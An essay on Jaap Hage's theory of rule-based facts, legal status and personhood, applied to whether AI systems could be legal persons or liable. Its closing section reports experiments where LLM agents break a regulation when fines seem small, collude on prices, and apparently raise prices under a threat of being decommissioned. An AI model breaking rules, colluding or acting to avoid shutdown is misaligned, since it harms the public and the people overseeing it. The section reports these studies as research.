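# Jaap Hage's social ontology of law and legal personhood for AI

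## Institutional facts in Searle and Hage

Jaap Hage is a legal philosopher and emeritus professor of jurisprudence at Maastricht University. He studied law and philosophy at Leiden, according to his Maastricht staff page, *Prof Dr Jaap Hage (J.C.)*, and worked first on legal logic and later on the basic concepts of law. His *Foundations and Building Blocks of Law* (2018) presents the later work at book length. It belongs partly to jurisprudence and partly to social ontology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) defines as the study of the nature and properties of the social world.

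A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. Whether an AI system could become one depends in part on what kind of fact legal personhood is. Physically examining a company's offices or staff would not reveal that it is a legal person, yet anyone who denies that the company can own land and owe taxes is wrong.

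### Searle's account

The best-known theory of such facts comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who begins by distinguishing brute facts from institutional facts. It is a brute fact that the Earth is 93 million miles from the Sun. People need the institution of measurement to state this fact, but the distance would exist without them. It is an institutional fact that someone is a professor at Berkeley, because this requires universities, professorships and the rules that constitute them. In "Constitutive Rules", a short restatement in Argumenta (2018), Searle gives these rules the standard form "X counts as Y in context C". Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that X denotes the natural object, Y its institutional description, and C the context in which the object has its function, so a particular line counts as the goal line during a football match.

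The Y term assigns what Searle calls a status function, which a thing can perform only because people collectively accept it as having a certain status. Paper and ink alone do not give a banknote its power to pay for things, and one person's private decision that a slip of paper is money does not make it money. That a piece of paper is a $20 bill is subjective in that it depends on people accepting it as money, but objective in that it is not just its holder's opinion. Such facts carry what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. The formula can also be applied to its own results. Uttering certain words counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as taking on a legal obligation, and taking on certain obligations counts as getting married.

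Searle calls rules of this form constitutive and contrasts them with regulative rules. A regulative rule governs something that people could do anyway. His example is the rule that Americans drive on the right, since they would still drive without it. A constitutive rule makes the activity possible. For example, someone who ignores most of the rules of chess is not playing chess. Searle allows that a set of rules can contain both kinds. The United States Constitution as a whole sets up a government, while its First Amendment restrains that government.

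### Social facts without rules

Searle mentions almost in passing that a group may treat someone as its leader without any prior rule for choosing leaders. Hage (2022) starts from a case of this kind in *Rules and the Social World*.

Hage first sorts facts by whether they depend on anyone's mind and whether they are the same for everybody. It is an objective fact that Mount Everest is higher than the Vaalserberg, a Dutch hill, because this depends on nobody's mind and holds for everyone. Whether Mozart was a better composer than Brahms depends on who is judging, and Hage puts the word "fact" in quotation marks for such subjective cases. Social facts fall in between. They depend on what the members of a group recognise, and they are the same for all members but may differ between groups. French law, for example, holds for every French legal subject, including those who have never heard of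 it, but it is not the law in China.

To recognise a fact, in the technical sense used here, is to believe that it exists and to tend to act on that belief. Sometimes recognition involves only the belief, as when Mary believes that yesterday's train to Groningen left at three, but usually it also involves the tendency to act. Hage's running example is Hendrik, the leader of the Maastricht Cycling Club. If the members all believed that Hendrik was their leader, but nobody ever acted differently because of it, they would not be recognising him as leader, since leadership must have consequences.

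For Hage, the members of the club must not only recognise Hendrik as leader but also believe that sufficiently many others recognise him and hold the same beliefs about their fellow cyclists. If each member privately followed Hendrik with no idea that the others did the same, the club would have no leader. The group must also treat leadership as a social matter, one that consensus can settle. Even if everybody believed that heat consists of calories, and believed that everybody else believed it, this would not be a social fact, because people take the nature of heat to be an objective matter. Once the group treats leadership as a social matter and recognises Hendrik in particular, he is the leader for everyone in the club. Petra, who does not recognise him, is making a mistake, and the others may criticise her for it.

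Hage calls such facts basic social facts. He does not say how many members are "sufficiently many", which matters more for a state whose citizens are divided about who governs them than for a cycling club. For large groups he relies partly on delegation. Most people leave it to chemists or traders to say what is gold, and to courts and other officials to say which rules are law. Hage (2024) adds in *How Law's Nature Influences Law's Logic* that people must recognise the courts as their representatives for this purpose, and must normally accept a rule as law because the courts do.

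### Rules, and rules that make rules

For Hage, a rule attaches a fact to another fact or to an event. A social rule exists in a group when enough members are disposed to recognise the rule's consequence once they believe its conditions hold, and tend to justify doing so by pointing to those conditions. For example, most Belgians who learn that a seller has transferred a book to Carole will treat her as its owner and, if asked why, will mention the transfer. If they also have the same kind of beliefs about one another's beliefs, the rule that a transfer makes the recipient the owner exists in Belgium. A social rule needs no text or legislator, and it lasts only as long as people remain disposed to apply it.

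Most legal rules, by contrast, are made by a legislature, under a social rule that whatever the legislature enacts in the proper form is law. Hage distinguishes the statute from the rule. Passing the statute is an event, and under the social rule a new rule exists as a result of that event. Hage calls rules with this origin rule-based rules. They can differ from people's habits, since a statutory rule may be valid even if hardly anybody acts on it. This is awkward for a theory on which social facts depend on recognition, because it is unclear in what sense the rule's consequences exist if people do not recognise them.

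Hage's answer relies on constructivist facts, which are social facts that a whole group can be wrong about because its own practice allows serious argument over them. Suppose the cycling club votes unanimously that the trip to the castle gardens in Arcen was the best of the year. It still makes sense to ask whether all the members were mistaken, whereas Hendrik's leadership is a conventional fact, which consensus settles. Which trip was best depends on the best possible argument from the objective facts and what the group already recognises. If somebody gives convincing reasons for a different trip, that trip was the best all along, and the members have discovered this. The same account explains the neglected statute. People who accept parliament as a lawmaker ought rationally to recognise what its rules entail, and for constructivist facts, whatever people rationally ought to recognise is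 the case.

Hage's 2024 article contains four arguments that legal facts are constructivist:

- If law were conventional, every lack of consensus would leave a gap in it, yet officials seldom decide cases as though they had found a gap.
- Lawyers sometimes argue against a settled consensus, and such arguments would be pointless if the consensus were final.
- The idea that a statute makes a rule valid has a point only if validity can run ahead of recognition.
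- Legal practice treats disputes over the correct interpretation of a statute as meaningful.

All four appeal to how lawyers behave. A legal positivist could reply to the first that judges who fill a gap in the law have good reason to present their choice as a finding. Hage claims only a provisional result, because he thinks the question of whether a kind of fact is constructivist is itself open to this sort of argument. He does not discuss legal persons here, but if he is right about legal facts in general, a company's legal personhood is a social fact that exists because of rules, and an entire legal community could be mistaken about it.

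### Why Hage calls every rule constitutive

Up to this point Hage and Searle differ mainly in their starting points. They disagree about regulative rules, which Hage, strictly speaking, does not believe exist. "Two Concepts of Constitutive Rules", published in the same issue of Argumenta as Searle's restatement, argues this using the example of a rule that gives home-owners the duty to clear snow from the pavement in front of their houses. If there are no home-owners, the rule still exists but nobody has the duty, so the rule and the duty are different things. The rule only creates the duty for each home-owner, and it is the duty that gives them a reason to clear the snow. A rule that makes somebody the chair of parliament works the same way, except that it creates a different kind of fact.

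The rule that car drivers must stop at red lights exists even when the road is empty and nobody has a duty to stop. When Henry drives up to a red light, there is a new fact, that Henry must stop. If he drives on because he denies having this duty, he fails to recognise a fact, as people do when they call a married man a bachelor. If he knows he must stop and drives on anyway, he makes no mistake about the facts but violates a duty. Hage distinguishes the two standards involved. The "ought" of rational thinking comes with every rule, while the "ought" of duty, which he calls deontic normativity, comes only with the duties that some rules create. A theory that treats the traffic rule as an order to Henry blurs this difference, because an order succeeds if Henry stops, whereas the rule has its full effect as soon as he has the duty, whether or not he stops.

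Hage denies that rules describe anything. The sentence "Thieves are punishable" is true or false when it reports the state of the law. As the wording of a rule it is neither, because the rule makes thieves punishable. He compares rules to the laws of logic and physics, which limit which facts can exist together. Where the rule exists, and leaving exceptions aside, nobody can be a thief without being punishable, and Jane would have been punishable if she had been a thief. Unlike the laws of logic, these constraints hold only in certain places and periods, and a legislature can create or repeal them.

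Searle could accept much of this. His contrast was about the activity of driving, which exists without the rule of the road, and Hage does not deny that. Hage's claim is that the duty does not exist without the rule. He distinguishes two senses of "constitutive". A rule may help to define a practice, as the rules of chess do, or it may create its own consequences by attaching facts to other facts. All rules create their consequences, but only some also define a practice, so the disagreement is partly about the word "constitutive". Hage's more substantial objection is that Searle's formula fits only one type of rule and leaves out, for instance, the rule that makes the vice-president president when the president dies. He also objects to the term "institutional fact", because he thinks social institutions are involved in only a limited number of cases. His own term, "rule-based fact", means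 a fact that exists because a rule attaches it to another fact or to an event.

A different objection to the snow example is that the rule may place everybody under a standing conditional duty to clear the snow if they own a home. The duty would then exist even when there are no home-owners, and the example would no longer separate the rule from the duty. Hage rejects a similar idea about contracts, that a general duty to keep one's contracts lies behind each particular obligation. Such a duty would only require people to do what they already have an obligation to do, and some contractual terms, such as the appointment of an arbiter, need not create obligations at all. Neither point applies neatly to traffic lights. Still, anyone who prefers the conditional reading has to explain what changes for Henry when the light turns red. The natural explanation is Hage's, that Henry now has a duty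 to stop which he lacked a moment earlier.

### The threat of a circle

Hage acknowledges that his account may seem circular, because rules exist as a matter of social fact and many social facts exist because of rules. He replies that the two are intertwined and that the difficulty is mainly in deciding where to start the explanation. He starts with social facts because some of them need no rules.

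This is a good reply for the traffic light. Henry's duty depends on a rule, which depends on an enactment and on a further rule about what enactments bring about. That further rule depends on what people are disposed to recognise and what they believe about one another. The chain ends with these attitudes, which are the same sort that make Hendrik a leader. People can justify themselves by citing the conditions of a rule without citing the rule. Otherwise the rule would have to exist before their attitudes could create it.

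The reply works less well for constructivist facts, which depend on what people rationally ought to recognise. Hage treats the standards of rationality as constructivist too, so people debate them by standards that are themselves open to debate. He accepts this remaining circularity. Existing conventions about good reasoning give the debate a starting point but, as with the question of the best cycling trip, do not settle it.

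### What the 2018 book defends

The publisher's description of Hage's book lists four theses that many legal theorists would dispute. One reads, "There are no regulative rules, and all rules are constitutive." The others are that there is a gap between fact and norm but none between Is and Ought; that legal powers differ from legal competences, and power-conferring rules do not exist; and that there is no obligation to comply with contracts. The book begins with language and facts, distinguishes three kinds of facts (presumably objective, subjective and social) and explains the role of rules in constituting one of them. It then analyses duties, obligations, permissions, competences, norms and rights, along with juridical acts, such as contracts, by which people change legal positions.

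Hage's articles cite chapter V of the book for the thesis that all rules are constitutive, pages 111 to 113 for the denial that rules prescribe behaviour, pages 57 to 70 for rules as constraints, and pages 97 to 102 for contracts. The articles of 2022 and 2024 give no page in the book for constructivist facts or the layered beliefs of the cycling club, so it is safer to credit those ideas to the articles. No chapter title mentions legal persons, so the theory's implications for them have to be drawn from Hage's general account of how rules give things a position in law.

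## Legal status and how a rule could make an AI system a legal person

*Conceptual Tools for Legislators Part 2: Pathways through the World of Law* (2013) describes legislation as building a "world of law", by which Hage means all the facts that result from applying legal rules. These facts belong to the same world as mountains and computers, though he calls everything else the "outside world". Legal rules can produce such facts without anybody noticing. In Hage's example, a rich woman dies alone in a cabin and leaves everything to a niece who has never heard of her. The niece owns the estate from the moment of death, even though nobody discovers the death for weeks.

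### Three kinds of rule

A dynamic rule creates, changes or ends a fact when an event occurs. If John promises Richard €100, a dynamic rule obligates John to pay from then on. A fact-to-fact rule attaches one fact to another that exists at the same time. For example, anyone who lives in the Netherlands has a duty to pay Dutch income tax, and the mayor of a city is competent to make emergency regulations for it.

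A counts-as rule makes one thing also count as something else. For example, causing a car accident may count as committing a tort, a wrong that obliges the wrongdoer to pay compensation. Such rules are needed because most other legal rules have conditions expressed in legal terms. The main Dutch rule on tort liability applies to "unlawful behaviour" and does not mention car accidents, so the crash must first count as unlawful behaviour.

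Hage shows all three kinds of rule at work in the sale of a Dutch house. The seller and the buyer sign a document. Under counts-as rules, the document is a sales contract and signing it is entering into a sales agreement. A dynamic rule then gives the seller an obligation to transfer the house and the buyer an obligation to pay for it. In the Netherlands this does not yet make the buyer the owner, so the two visit a notary, who draws up a deed of transfer. What happens there counts as delivery, which in turn counts as a valid transfer if two conditions hold. The seller must have an obligation to transfer the house, which the sales agreement has already created, and she must be competent to transfer it. A fact-to-fact rule makes her competent as long as she owns the house. If both conditions hold, a dynamic rule ends her ownership and makes the buyer the owner. A fact-to-fact rule then permits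 him to demolish the house.

### Status as an intermediate fact

Ownership is a legal status, a rule-based position to which further rules attach consequences. Hage pictures a status as a box with its possible grounds on the left and its consequences on the right, a diagram inspired by the legal philosopher Alf Ross. For example, someone can become a criminal suspect if there are good reasons to assume that they committed a crime, or if a prosecution has begun. The consequences are the compulsory measures that a prosecutor may take only against suspects. If there were six such measures, a legislature would need twelve rules to connect both grounds directly to every measure. With the status in between, it would need eight, and adding a third ground would require only one more rule.

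According to Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, Ross concluded from this that such intermediate terms only present a set of rules and have no meaning apart from the link between grounds and consequences. Hage argues that being a suspect is a fact, because much of what people say about facts makes sense only if rule-based facts are real. For Ross, then, calling a company a legal person is shorthand for a list of rules, while for Hage it states a fact that people could overlook, as the niece did with her inheritance. On either view, a legislature can add a new ground for an existing status.

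Most legal statuses are intermediate steps between input facts and output facts. Input facts are events or facts in the outside world under their legal description, such as a signing that counts as an agreement. Output facts, which are mainly duties, obligations, prohibitions and permissions, can lead people to act. Hage advises legislators to make sure every input fact leads to some output fact, because otherwise the law could just as well ignore the input.

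### From legal status to legal personhood

Hage (2017), in *Basic Concepts of Law*, a chapter in a textbook for law students, deals with legal persons directly. It uses "legal subject" for anything to which legal rules assign rights, duties or competences. Human beings are natural persons, while organisations with this status, such as foundations, companies, municipalities and states, are legal persons in the narrower sense. Legal subjects are typically human, but Hage writes that in theory the law can give the status "to anyone or anything it wants". The same sentence appears in the first edition of *Introduction to Law* (2014), which Hage edited with Bram Akkermans. The textbook does not argue for the claim, but Hage's theory supplies an argument that also covers AI systems:

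1. A legal status exists because a rule attaches it to another fact or to an event. Hage states this in the 2013 article.
2. A rule can attach a status to almost any kind of fact. Hage states this for most kinds, and doubts it only for matters of taste, such as whether spinach tastes good.
3. Being a legal person is a legal status. Hage states this in the textbook.
4. That a particular AI system exists, or that an official has registered it, is a fact or event that can trigger a rule. This applies Hage's theory to a case that neither the article nor the textbook's account of legal subjects mentions.
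5. Therefore a valid rule could make an AI system a legal person. This follows from the theory, but Hage does not state it in these works.

None of the premises concerns what an AI system can think or feel, so they would support the same conclusion about an object such as a teaspoon. The only restriction is that the rule must be valid. A gardening club, for example, could not create a legal person by declaring something to be one, because it is not competent to make such rules. Whether any legislature should make such a rule is a separate question.

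### A statute for delivery robots

Suppose a parliament passes a statute that makes every delivery robot in a public register a legal person. Each robot can own property, must have liability insurance, and acts through a human operator. The table shows what happens to one robot, from registration to the seizure of its assets.

| What happens or is the case | Kind of rule | Resulting legal fact |
|---|---|---|
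| An official types the robot's serial number into a database | Counts-as | This is the robot's registration |
| The registration takes place | Dynamic | The robot is a legal person from then on |
| The robot is a legal person | Fact-to-fact | It can own property and is competent to buy and sell it |
| The robot is a legal person | Fact-to-fact | It has a duty to insure itself |
| The operator signs a contract on the robot's behalf | Counts-as | The robot has entered into the contract |
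| The robot knocks over a pedestrian | Counts-as | The robot has committed a tort |
| The robot has committed a tort | Dynamic | It has an obligation to pay compensation |
| A court orders payment and the pedestrian hires a bailiff | Dynamic | The bailiff may seize the robot's assets |

Hage defines a juridical act, such as making a contract, as an act that someone performs intending to bring about legal consequences, and to which the law attaches those consequences because the person intended them. It is doubtful whether a delivery robot can have such intentions. The statute's rule about the operator's signature avoids this difficulty, because the operator has the intention and the operator's act counts as the robot's.

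The robot's duty to insure itself and its debt to the pedestrian also arise differently. In Hage's terminology, the first is a duty, which comes with a status, and the second is an obligation, which results from an event. Hage notes in a 2015 chapter, *The (onto)logical structure of law*, that a fact-to-fact rule connects two facts only while the rule exists. If parliament repealed the insurance rule, every registered robot would lose the duty at once, even though nothing had happened to the robots themselves.

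The new status also affects strangers. If the robot buys a spare battery, passers-by must not damage it. On Hage's analysis of property, everybody already has a general duty not to damage what belongs to others, and that duty now covers the battery without any change to the rule. More broadly, Novelli and colleagues say that a rule such as "whoever wrongfully harms another must compensate them" can be read as containing a hidden condition that both parties are persons. A registered robot might then be able to claim damages from someone who kicks it, even if legislators did not foresee this.

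### What the word "person" leaves open

Whether the robot can claim damages depends on which rights and duties come with its status, and the word "person" does not settle this. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, criticises what he calls the Orthodox View, on which an entity is a legal person if it holds, or can hold, any legal right or duty. On his own bundle theory a legal person holds a large number of particular rights and duties, which he calls incidents. Some are passive, in that even an infant can have them:

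- protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity
- being able to own property, and not being something that others can own
- being able to sue, with the help of a representative, and to be the victim of a crime.

The active incidents are the ability to manage one's own legal affairs and legal responsibility for one's actions. An entity can be a legal person without all of these, and there is no sharp boundary.

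Kurki applies the theory to a Virginia statute that gives a delivery robot on a pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. On the Orthodox View, the robot would be a legal person if these rights are genuine. Kurki doubts that they are, since the same statute gives rights to bicycles. The wording may just be a short way to apply pedestrian traffic rules to robots. On the bundle theory, the robots are not legal persons whether or not the rights are genuine, because they lack nearly all the incidents of legal personhood. For instance, a driver who ran over one would presumably have to compensate its owner.

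The imaginary registered robot comes closer, since it has property, contracts and debts. But the statute doesn't prevent the operator from owning the robot. The robot would then own a battery and also be the operator's property. Kurki allows for this, because he thinks something can be both a person and a thing, each to a limited extent.

Hage would probably accept most of this. His textbook explains that the consequences of being a legal subject differ between fields of law. A newspaper company can exercise freedom of expression, but it is unclear what a right to physical integrity would mean for it, and he wonders whether it makes sense to ask if a municipality had a guilty mind. The derivation still holds, but its conclusion settles little. If a parliament enacted only the sentence "registered robots are legal persons", the courts would have to work out which of the many rules about persons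 applied to those robots.

### Why the consequences belong together

To work that out, the courts would want to know the purpose of the status. Novelli and colleagues distinguish three questions about legal personality: under what conditions an entity has it, what follows from having it, and what justifies attaching those consequences to those conditions. Hage's diagram of grounds and consequences covers only the first two.

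Novelli and colleagues use a thought experiment by the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer to show that rules do not explain everything about a practice. The people of Ruritania move chess pieces according to the usual rules, but as a religious ritual, with no idea of winning or losing. Since the rules are the same, something other than the rules must make chess a competitive game elsewhere. Novelli and colleagues call concepts such as victory "meta-institutional", because the institution presupposes them and its rules do not create them. They argue that legal personality presupposes concepts such as agency, sentience, vulnerability and economic expediency, and that their relevance varies with the field of law. Criminal law stresses rational behaviour, while religious and moral ideas about the sacredness of life influence medical law. There may therefore be good reasons to treat an entity as a person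 in one field but not the other.

The robot statute probably combines property, insurance and seizure so that injured pedestrians have something to claim against. That is a reason for the robot to have assets, but not for it to have a right to bodily integrity, and a court that knew this could reject a claim that kicking the robot was an assault. Hage tells legislators that the world of law should influence human behaviour, but this is too general to show which consequences belong under which status. His theory explains how a status can exist, but explaining why a legal order has the statuses it has also requires an account of purposes. This does not undermine the derivation, since Novelli and colleagues agree that each legal system's own rules fix the conditions and consequences of personality.

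They also suggest that, while legislators remain undecided about personality, the law could give some autonomous AI systems a lesser status, similar to the one Italian courts have given unborn children. Those courts have held that an unborn child is a "legal subject", though not a person, and that injury to it can give rise to damages.

### Whether a legislature could be mistaken

If legal facts are constructivist, as Hage argues, an entire legal community can be wrong about them. It might therefore be possible to argue that a registered robot is not a legal person, whatever parliament has enacted.

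Kurki offers an argument of this kind against what he calls the "Anything-Goes View", which holds that a legal authority can make anything a legal person simply by deciding to. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales defend this view specifically for AI. Kurki's counterexample is a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. It is hard to see what a statute making this sip a legal person would mean. He thinks a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can be good or bad for it. A statute about a river may be valid, but the best explanation of it may be that something other than the river has received the rights. Whether rivers can be legal persons is "a matter of argumentation, rather than of fiat".

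Kurki distinguishes a legal person from a "legal platform", a bundle of rights and duties under a name, such as a one-person company that its owner can sell. Someone could argue that the statute only creates a platform with the robot's serial number as its name, through which the operator does business.

This argument has limited force against Hage, who holds that people who accept parliament as a lawmaker are rationally committed to what its statutes entail. To show that parliament was mistaken, a critic would need reasons that the legal system recognises, such as a conflict with the constitution. A philosophical theory about interests would not be enough unless the law already gave interests that role. Kurki himself separates the lawyer's standpoint from the philosopher's. Lawyers who describe the duties of priests towards a sacred rock may have to assume that the rock has a will, while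 a philosopher can deny that the rock is a legal person. Kurki and Hage could therefore agree on what a court should decide in the robot's case but disagree on how to explain the decision.

Hage's remarks on hard cases are a bigger problem for the derivation. He contrasts the niece's inheritance with the 2010 prosecution of the Dutch politician Geert Wilders for hate speech, in which one issue was whether hate speech against Islam counts as hate speech against Muslims. In that case the rules gave the court reasons but did not produce the outcome by themselves. Hage considers this picture of rules as tools for argument ultimately more fundamental, although he prefers the picture of a world of law when the topic is legislation. The first lawsuits about registered robots would probably resemble the Wilders case more than the inheritance. A valid statute would give the courts a strong reason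 to treat the robot as a legal person, but they would still have to argue about what followed.

Under constructivism, an AI system would already be a legal person if the best argument from existing law led to that conclusion, even if nobody had noticed. Novelli and colleagues think it inappropriate to confer general personality on AI systems through interpretation alone, because these systems are too different from existing legal persons for analogies to be reliable and because the choice has important political implications.

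### How a legal status changes anything

Hage argues that legal facts, such as a legal status, are immaterial and so cannot cause anything directly, and that legal rules create only further legal facts. For example, when a woman is proud to chair a charity, her belief that she is the chair, rather than the fact itself, makes her proud.

Hage develops the point through a problem in the work of the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that behaviour is illegal only if the law attaches a sanction to it. A rule cannot lock anybody up, only create a duty for an official to do so. That duty then needs its own sanction, which another official has a duty to apply, and so on. Kelsen ended this chain by giving the last official only a power to apply the sanction, since nobody can violate a power. Hage replaces the power with a permission, because taking away someone's goods is a physical act that requires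 no legal competence. But he adds that a permission is also just a legal status, and nothing happens until somebody uses it. The law affects the outside world because people know about their duties and permissions and act on them. Bailiffs, for example, can be expected to do their duty, though Hage regards the reliability of officials as an empirical question.

The registered robot has a duty to insure itself, but someone has to know about this duty and buy the policy. That is primarily the operator, because Hage mentions only human beings and collective actors such as states as capable of being motivated by a duty. A robot whose software renewed the policy automatically would protect pedestrians just as well, whether or not one called the software motivated.

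Hage gives human rights law as an example of a path that often stops too early. Treaties impose duties on states but, apart from special settings such as the European Convention on Human Rights, give rights holders few means of enforcing their rights. The robot statute could fail similarly. If the operator never bought insurance and kept the robot's bank account empty, the robot would still be a legal person with an obligation to pay, and the bailiff would have permission to seize its assets, but the pedestrian would get at most the used robot itself.

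## Agency, responsibility and liability as matters of attribution

Under the imaginary robot statute, knocking over a pedestrian counts as a tort committed by the robot. Many people would object that a robot cannot really commit anything, so making it pay is confused or at least pointless. Hage answers this objection in work on liability that does not depend on legal personhood. *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (Hage 2016) reverses the usual comparison by claiming that human beings are like autonomous agents. He uses this term for computer programs that interact with the outside world without human interference, such as share-trading programs, "intelligent" thermostats and self-driving cars. He gives the full argument in a 2017 article.

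### Responsibility and the physical side of acts

Hage distinguishes being responsible for an act, which means being its author, from being liable for it, which means having to bear the consequences, usually damages in private law and punishment in criminal law, although the word "responsibility" can cover both. Responsibility and liability can fall on different parties, as when an employer has to pay for damage that an employee caused.

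Hage finds it dubious to hold humans but not machines responsible on the ground that only humans act intentionally and of their own free will. This is the usual reason for denying that machines are responsible, and he grants, for the sake of argument, that machines have neither intentions nor a will. But the physical side of a human act belongs to the same chain of physical events as a machine's movements, and he sees no evidence that an intention, as a conscious experience, influences that chain. Intentions probably have counterparts in the brain, but then the brain states move the muscles. The difference in responsibility would therefore rest on something that does not affect what physically happens.

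This premise proves less than it seems to. If intentions have counterparts in the brain, someone who hits a neighbour on purpose differs physically from someone who stumbles into him, and a thermostat may have nothing comparable. Hage has removed conscious experience from the causal explanation, but not the physical organisation that people have and thermostats lack. Anyone who wants to exclude machines on this ground must still say which organisation matters, and a sufficiently sophisticated program might have it.

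### Two views of agency

People experience themselves as acting on purpose. On what Hage calls the realist view, this experience is like seeing a house, because intention and free will exist whether or not anybody experiences them. He is not sure anyone explicitly holds this view. He defends the attributivist view, on which people ascribe intention and free will to themselves and one another. If someone does something understandable and no outside force seems to be involved, observers assume she acted intentionally. If they also find no cause they consider illegitimate, they count the act as free. People decide which causes are illegitimate, and therefore which acts are free.

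Hage also treats acts, causes and responsibility as matters of attribution. A father who deliberately fails to feed his baby has acted, although his body did nothing. A lawyer who identifies the cause of some damage is giving one event the status of cause, and Hage thinks scientists do much the same. If causes are attributed, responsibility for an act that consists in causing a result must be attributed too. People can discover facts that are grounds for attributing responsibility, but they can't discover responsibility itself as they might discover a pond in a forest.

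Hage concludes that people could in theory attribute agency and responsibility "to anything, and on any grounds". They have attributed acts to gods and animals, and they hold organisations liable, so they could do the same with autonomous agents. As with legal status, this possibility does little to answer Hage's main question, which is whether the attribution is desirable.

Hage thinks that attributing agency is often justified. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this best explains or predicts its behaviour. For example, the easiest way to predict that a self-driving car will take a detour is to assume that it is trying to reach its destination and knows about the roadworks. But this is no reason to make the car pay for an accident, so liability needs a separate justification.

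### The argument against desert

The traditional justification for liability is that people who wrongfully cause damage deserve it. Hage begins his reply by distinguishing, as John Rawls did, between justification within a practice and justification of the practice itself. A court can justify a judgment against a careless driver by showing that the conditions of tort law are met, but this does not show that a society should have tort law. Hage criticises the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for trying to justify legal practice by understanding it from within, because understanding why people do something does not show that they should continue.

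Desert therefore needs a basis outside tort law. The most promising one is people's capacity to recognise that an act would be wrong and avoid it for that reason, which philosophers call reason-responsiveness. To examine it without relying on the law's own idea of capacity, Hage asks what it was possible for the person to do.

Suppose Jane did not visit her mother. She could have done so if there is a possible world in which she does, but a world is possible only relative to certain constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics. Particular facts can be constraints too. If John has just dyed his hair brown, it cannot be red now. If only the laws of logic and physics counted, everybody would have the same capacities. Facts about the individual, such as whether Jane can drive, must therefore count as well, but it is difficult to decide which ones.

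Hage argues that neither answer supports desert:

- If every fact and law counts, Jane's behaviour is either determined, so that she could not have done anything else, or arbitrary. Everything about Jane is already among the constraints, so nothing is left over with which she could make the difference.
- If only some facts count, someone has to choose them. Hage's example is a driver who causes an accident because his children are quarrelling in the back seat. Lawyers take into account that he can generally drive and ignore the quarrel, and so conclude that he could have avoided the accident. This choice expresses a view about what drivers ought to cope with. The driver's capacity has become an attribution within the practice that it was meant to justify.

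Some philosophers who ground desert in reason-responsiveness would reply that reason-responsiveness is a general ability, which people keep even when they fail to use it. A driver who normally brakes for children and slows down in fog can respond to reasons for driving carefully, and he has this ability on the day of the accident too, just as a parked car has a top speed. Ignoring the quarrel only makes the question one about his general ability, which a driving test could help to answer. Defenders of free will who reject determinism would add that an undetermined choice need not be arbitrary.

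The reply shows convincingly that the driver's general ability is more than an attribution, because choosing which facts to hold fixed does not make the answer a matter of choice. Courts can also find that someone had this ability and still not hold him liable, which is hard to reconcile with Hage's claim that capacity and responsibility form a single judgment. But that the driver had the general ability does not show that he could have used it at that moment, with the children quarrelling behind him. Defenders of desert still have to explain why failing to use an ability makes someone deserve to bear a loss. They may regard this as a basic moral principle, but Hage, who describes himself as a utilitarian of some kind, would ask what good the principle does.

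Even if desert survives, it does not clearly exclude machines. A program that responded to reasons in a wide enough range of situations would have the same general ability as the driver. A defender of desert would have to add another condition, such as consciousness, to exclude such a program.

### Three purposes of liability

Hage instead justifies liability by its effects. This avoids the dilemma about capacity, because liability can influence future behaviour even if everything people do is determined. He assumes three desirable purposes for liability and calls his assessment of them speculative.

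One reason to hold agents liable is to satisfy people who believe that agents should bear the consequences of what they did. Hage thinks this belief is false but common, so holding human beings liable does satisfy people. Few believe that machines deserve liability, so holding machines liable would satisfy few people. He mentions one exception, which he credits to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, that some people think programs that earn money by trading shares deserve to pay tax.

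Another purpose is to influence other agents. Humans do not identify with machines, which weakens the effect, but they might conclude that if even machines are liable, they themselves certainly are. Other machines might reason the same way, if liability can influence machines at all.

Liability may also be meant to influence the agent itself, and the crucial question is then whether the agent can take its liability into account. A simple program will not respond to its liability. A programmer who expects the program to be held liable may make it more careful, but then liability works through a human being. The closest parallel to human liability would be a program that knew it could be liable and took this into account. Hage thinks such a program would need a broad aim, such as making a profit, rather than a single task. In 2017 he wrote that he knew of no working system of this kind, but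 he thought it quite likely that people could already build one.

Hage concludes that there seems to be no fundamental reason why autonomous systems should not be liable for what they do. Holding them liable may still be undesirable at present, because making programmers or users liable may work better. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between systems and over time. In the 2016 paper, Hage calls his answer "guardedly affirmative", because it is sometimes desirable to hold autonomous agents liable.

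### How AI agents respond to sanctions

Hage's remark about working systems is now out of date. Agents built on language models can read about a penalty and change what they do, though not always as intended. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers. The cheapest of these charged $5,200, while an uncertified supplier charged $2,800. Ten models always complied when no penalty was mentioned. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The response depends heavily on the model, since five models always complied even with the small fine.

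Okamoto and colleagues also found some support for Hage's idea that liability can influence other agents. When the regulation was worded more neutrally and enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it learned that another company had been fined. However, the fines apparently fall on the company, and the agent takes them into account on its employer's behalf. The results therefore support making users liable at least as much as making the agent liable.

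*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included a threat aimed more directly at the agents. GPT-4.1 played five companies selling metal. A warning that colluding sellers would lose their trading licences lowered the average price from $90.52 to $86.24. A message from the chief executive that sellers with poor profit margins would be "decommissioned" raised it to $96.26, and adding the licence warning then made almost no difference. The threat of being decommissioned may have influenced the agents more than the threat of losing the licence. However, the chief executive also told them that buyers needed the metal and that stocks were limited, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the threat.

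Enforcement can matter more than the wording of a rule. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents run competing firms and found severe collusion in half of the ungoverned runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce it. When a separate program monitored the market and enforced published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6%. This system also offered offenders ways to regain good standing, so the penalties may not explain the whole drop.

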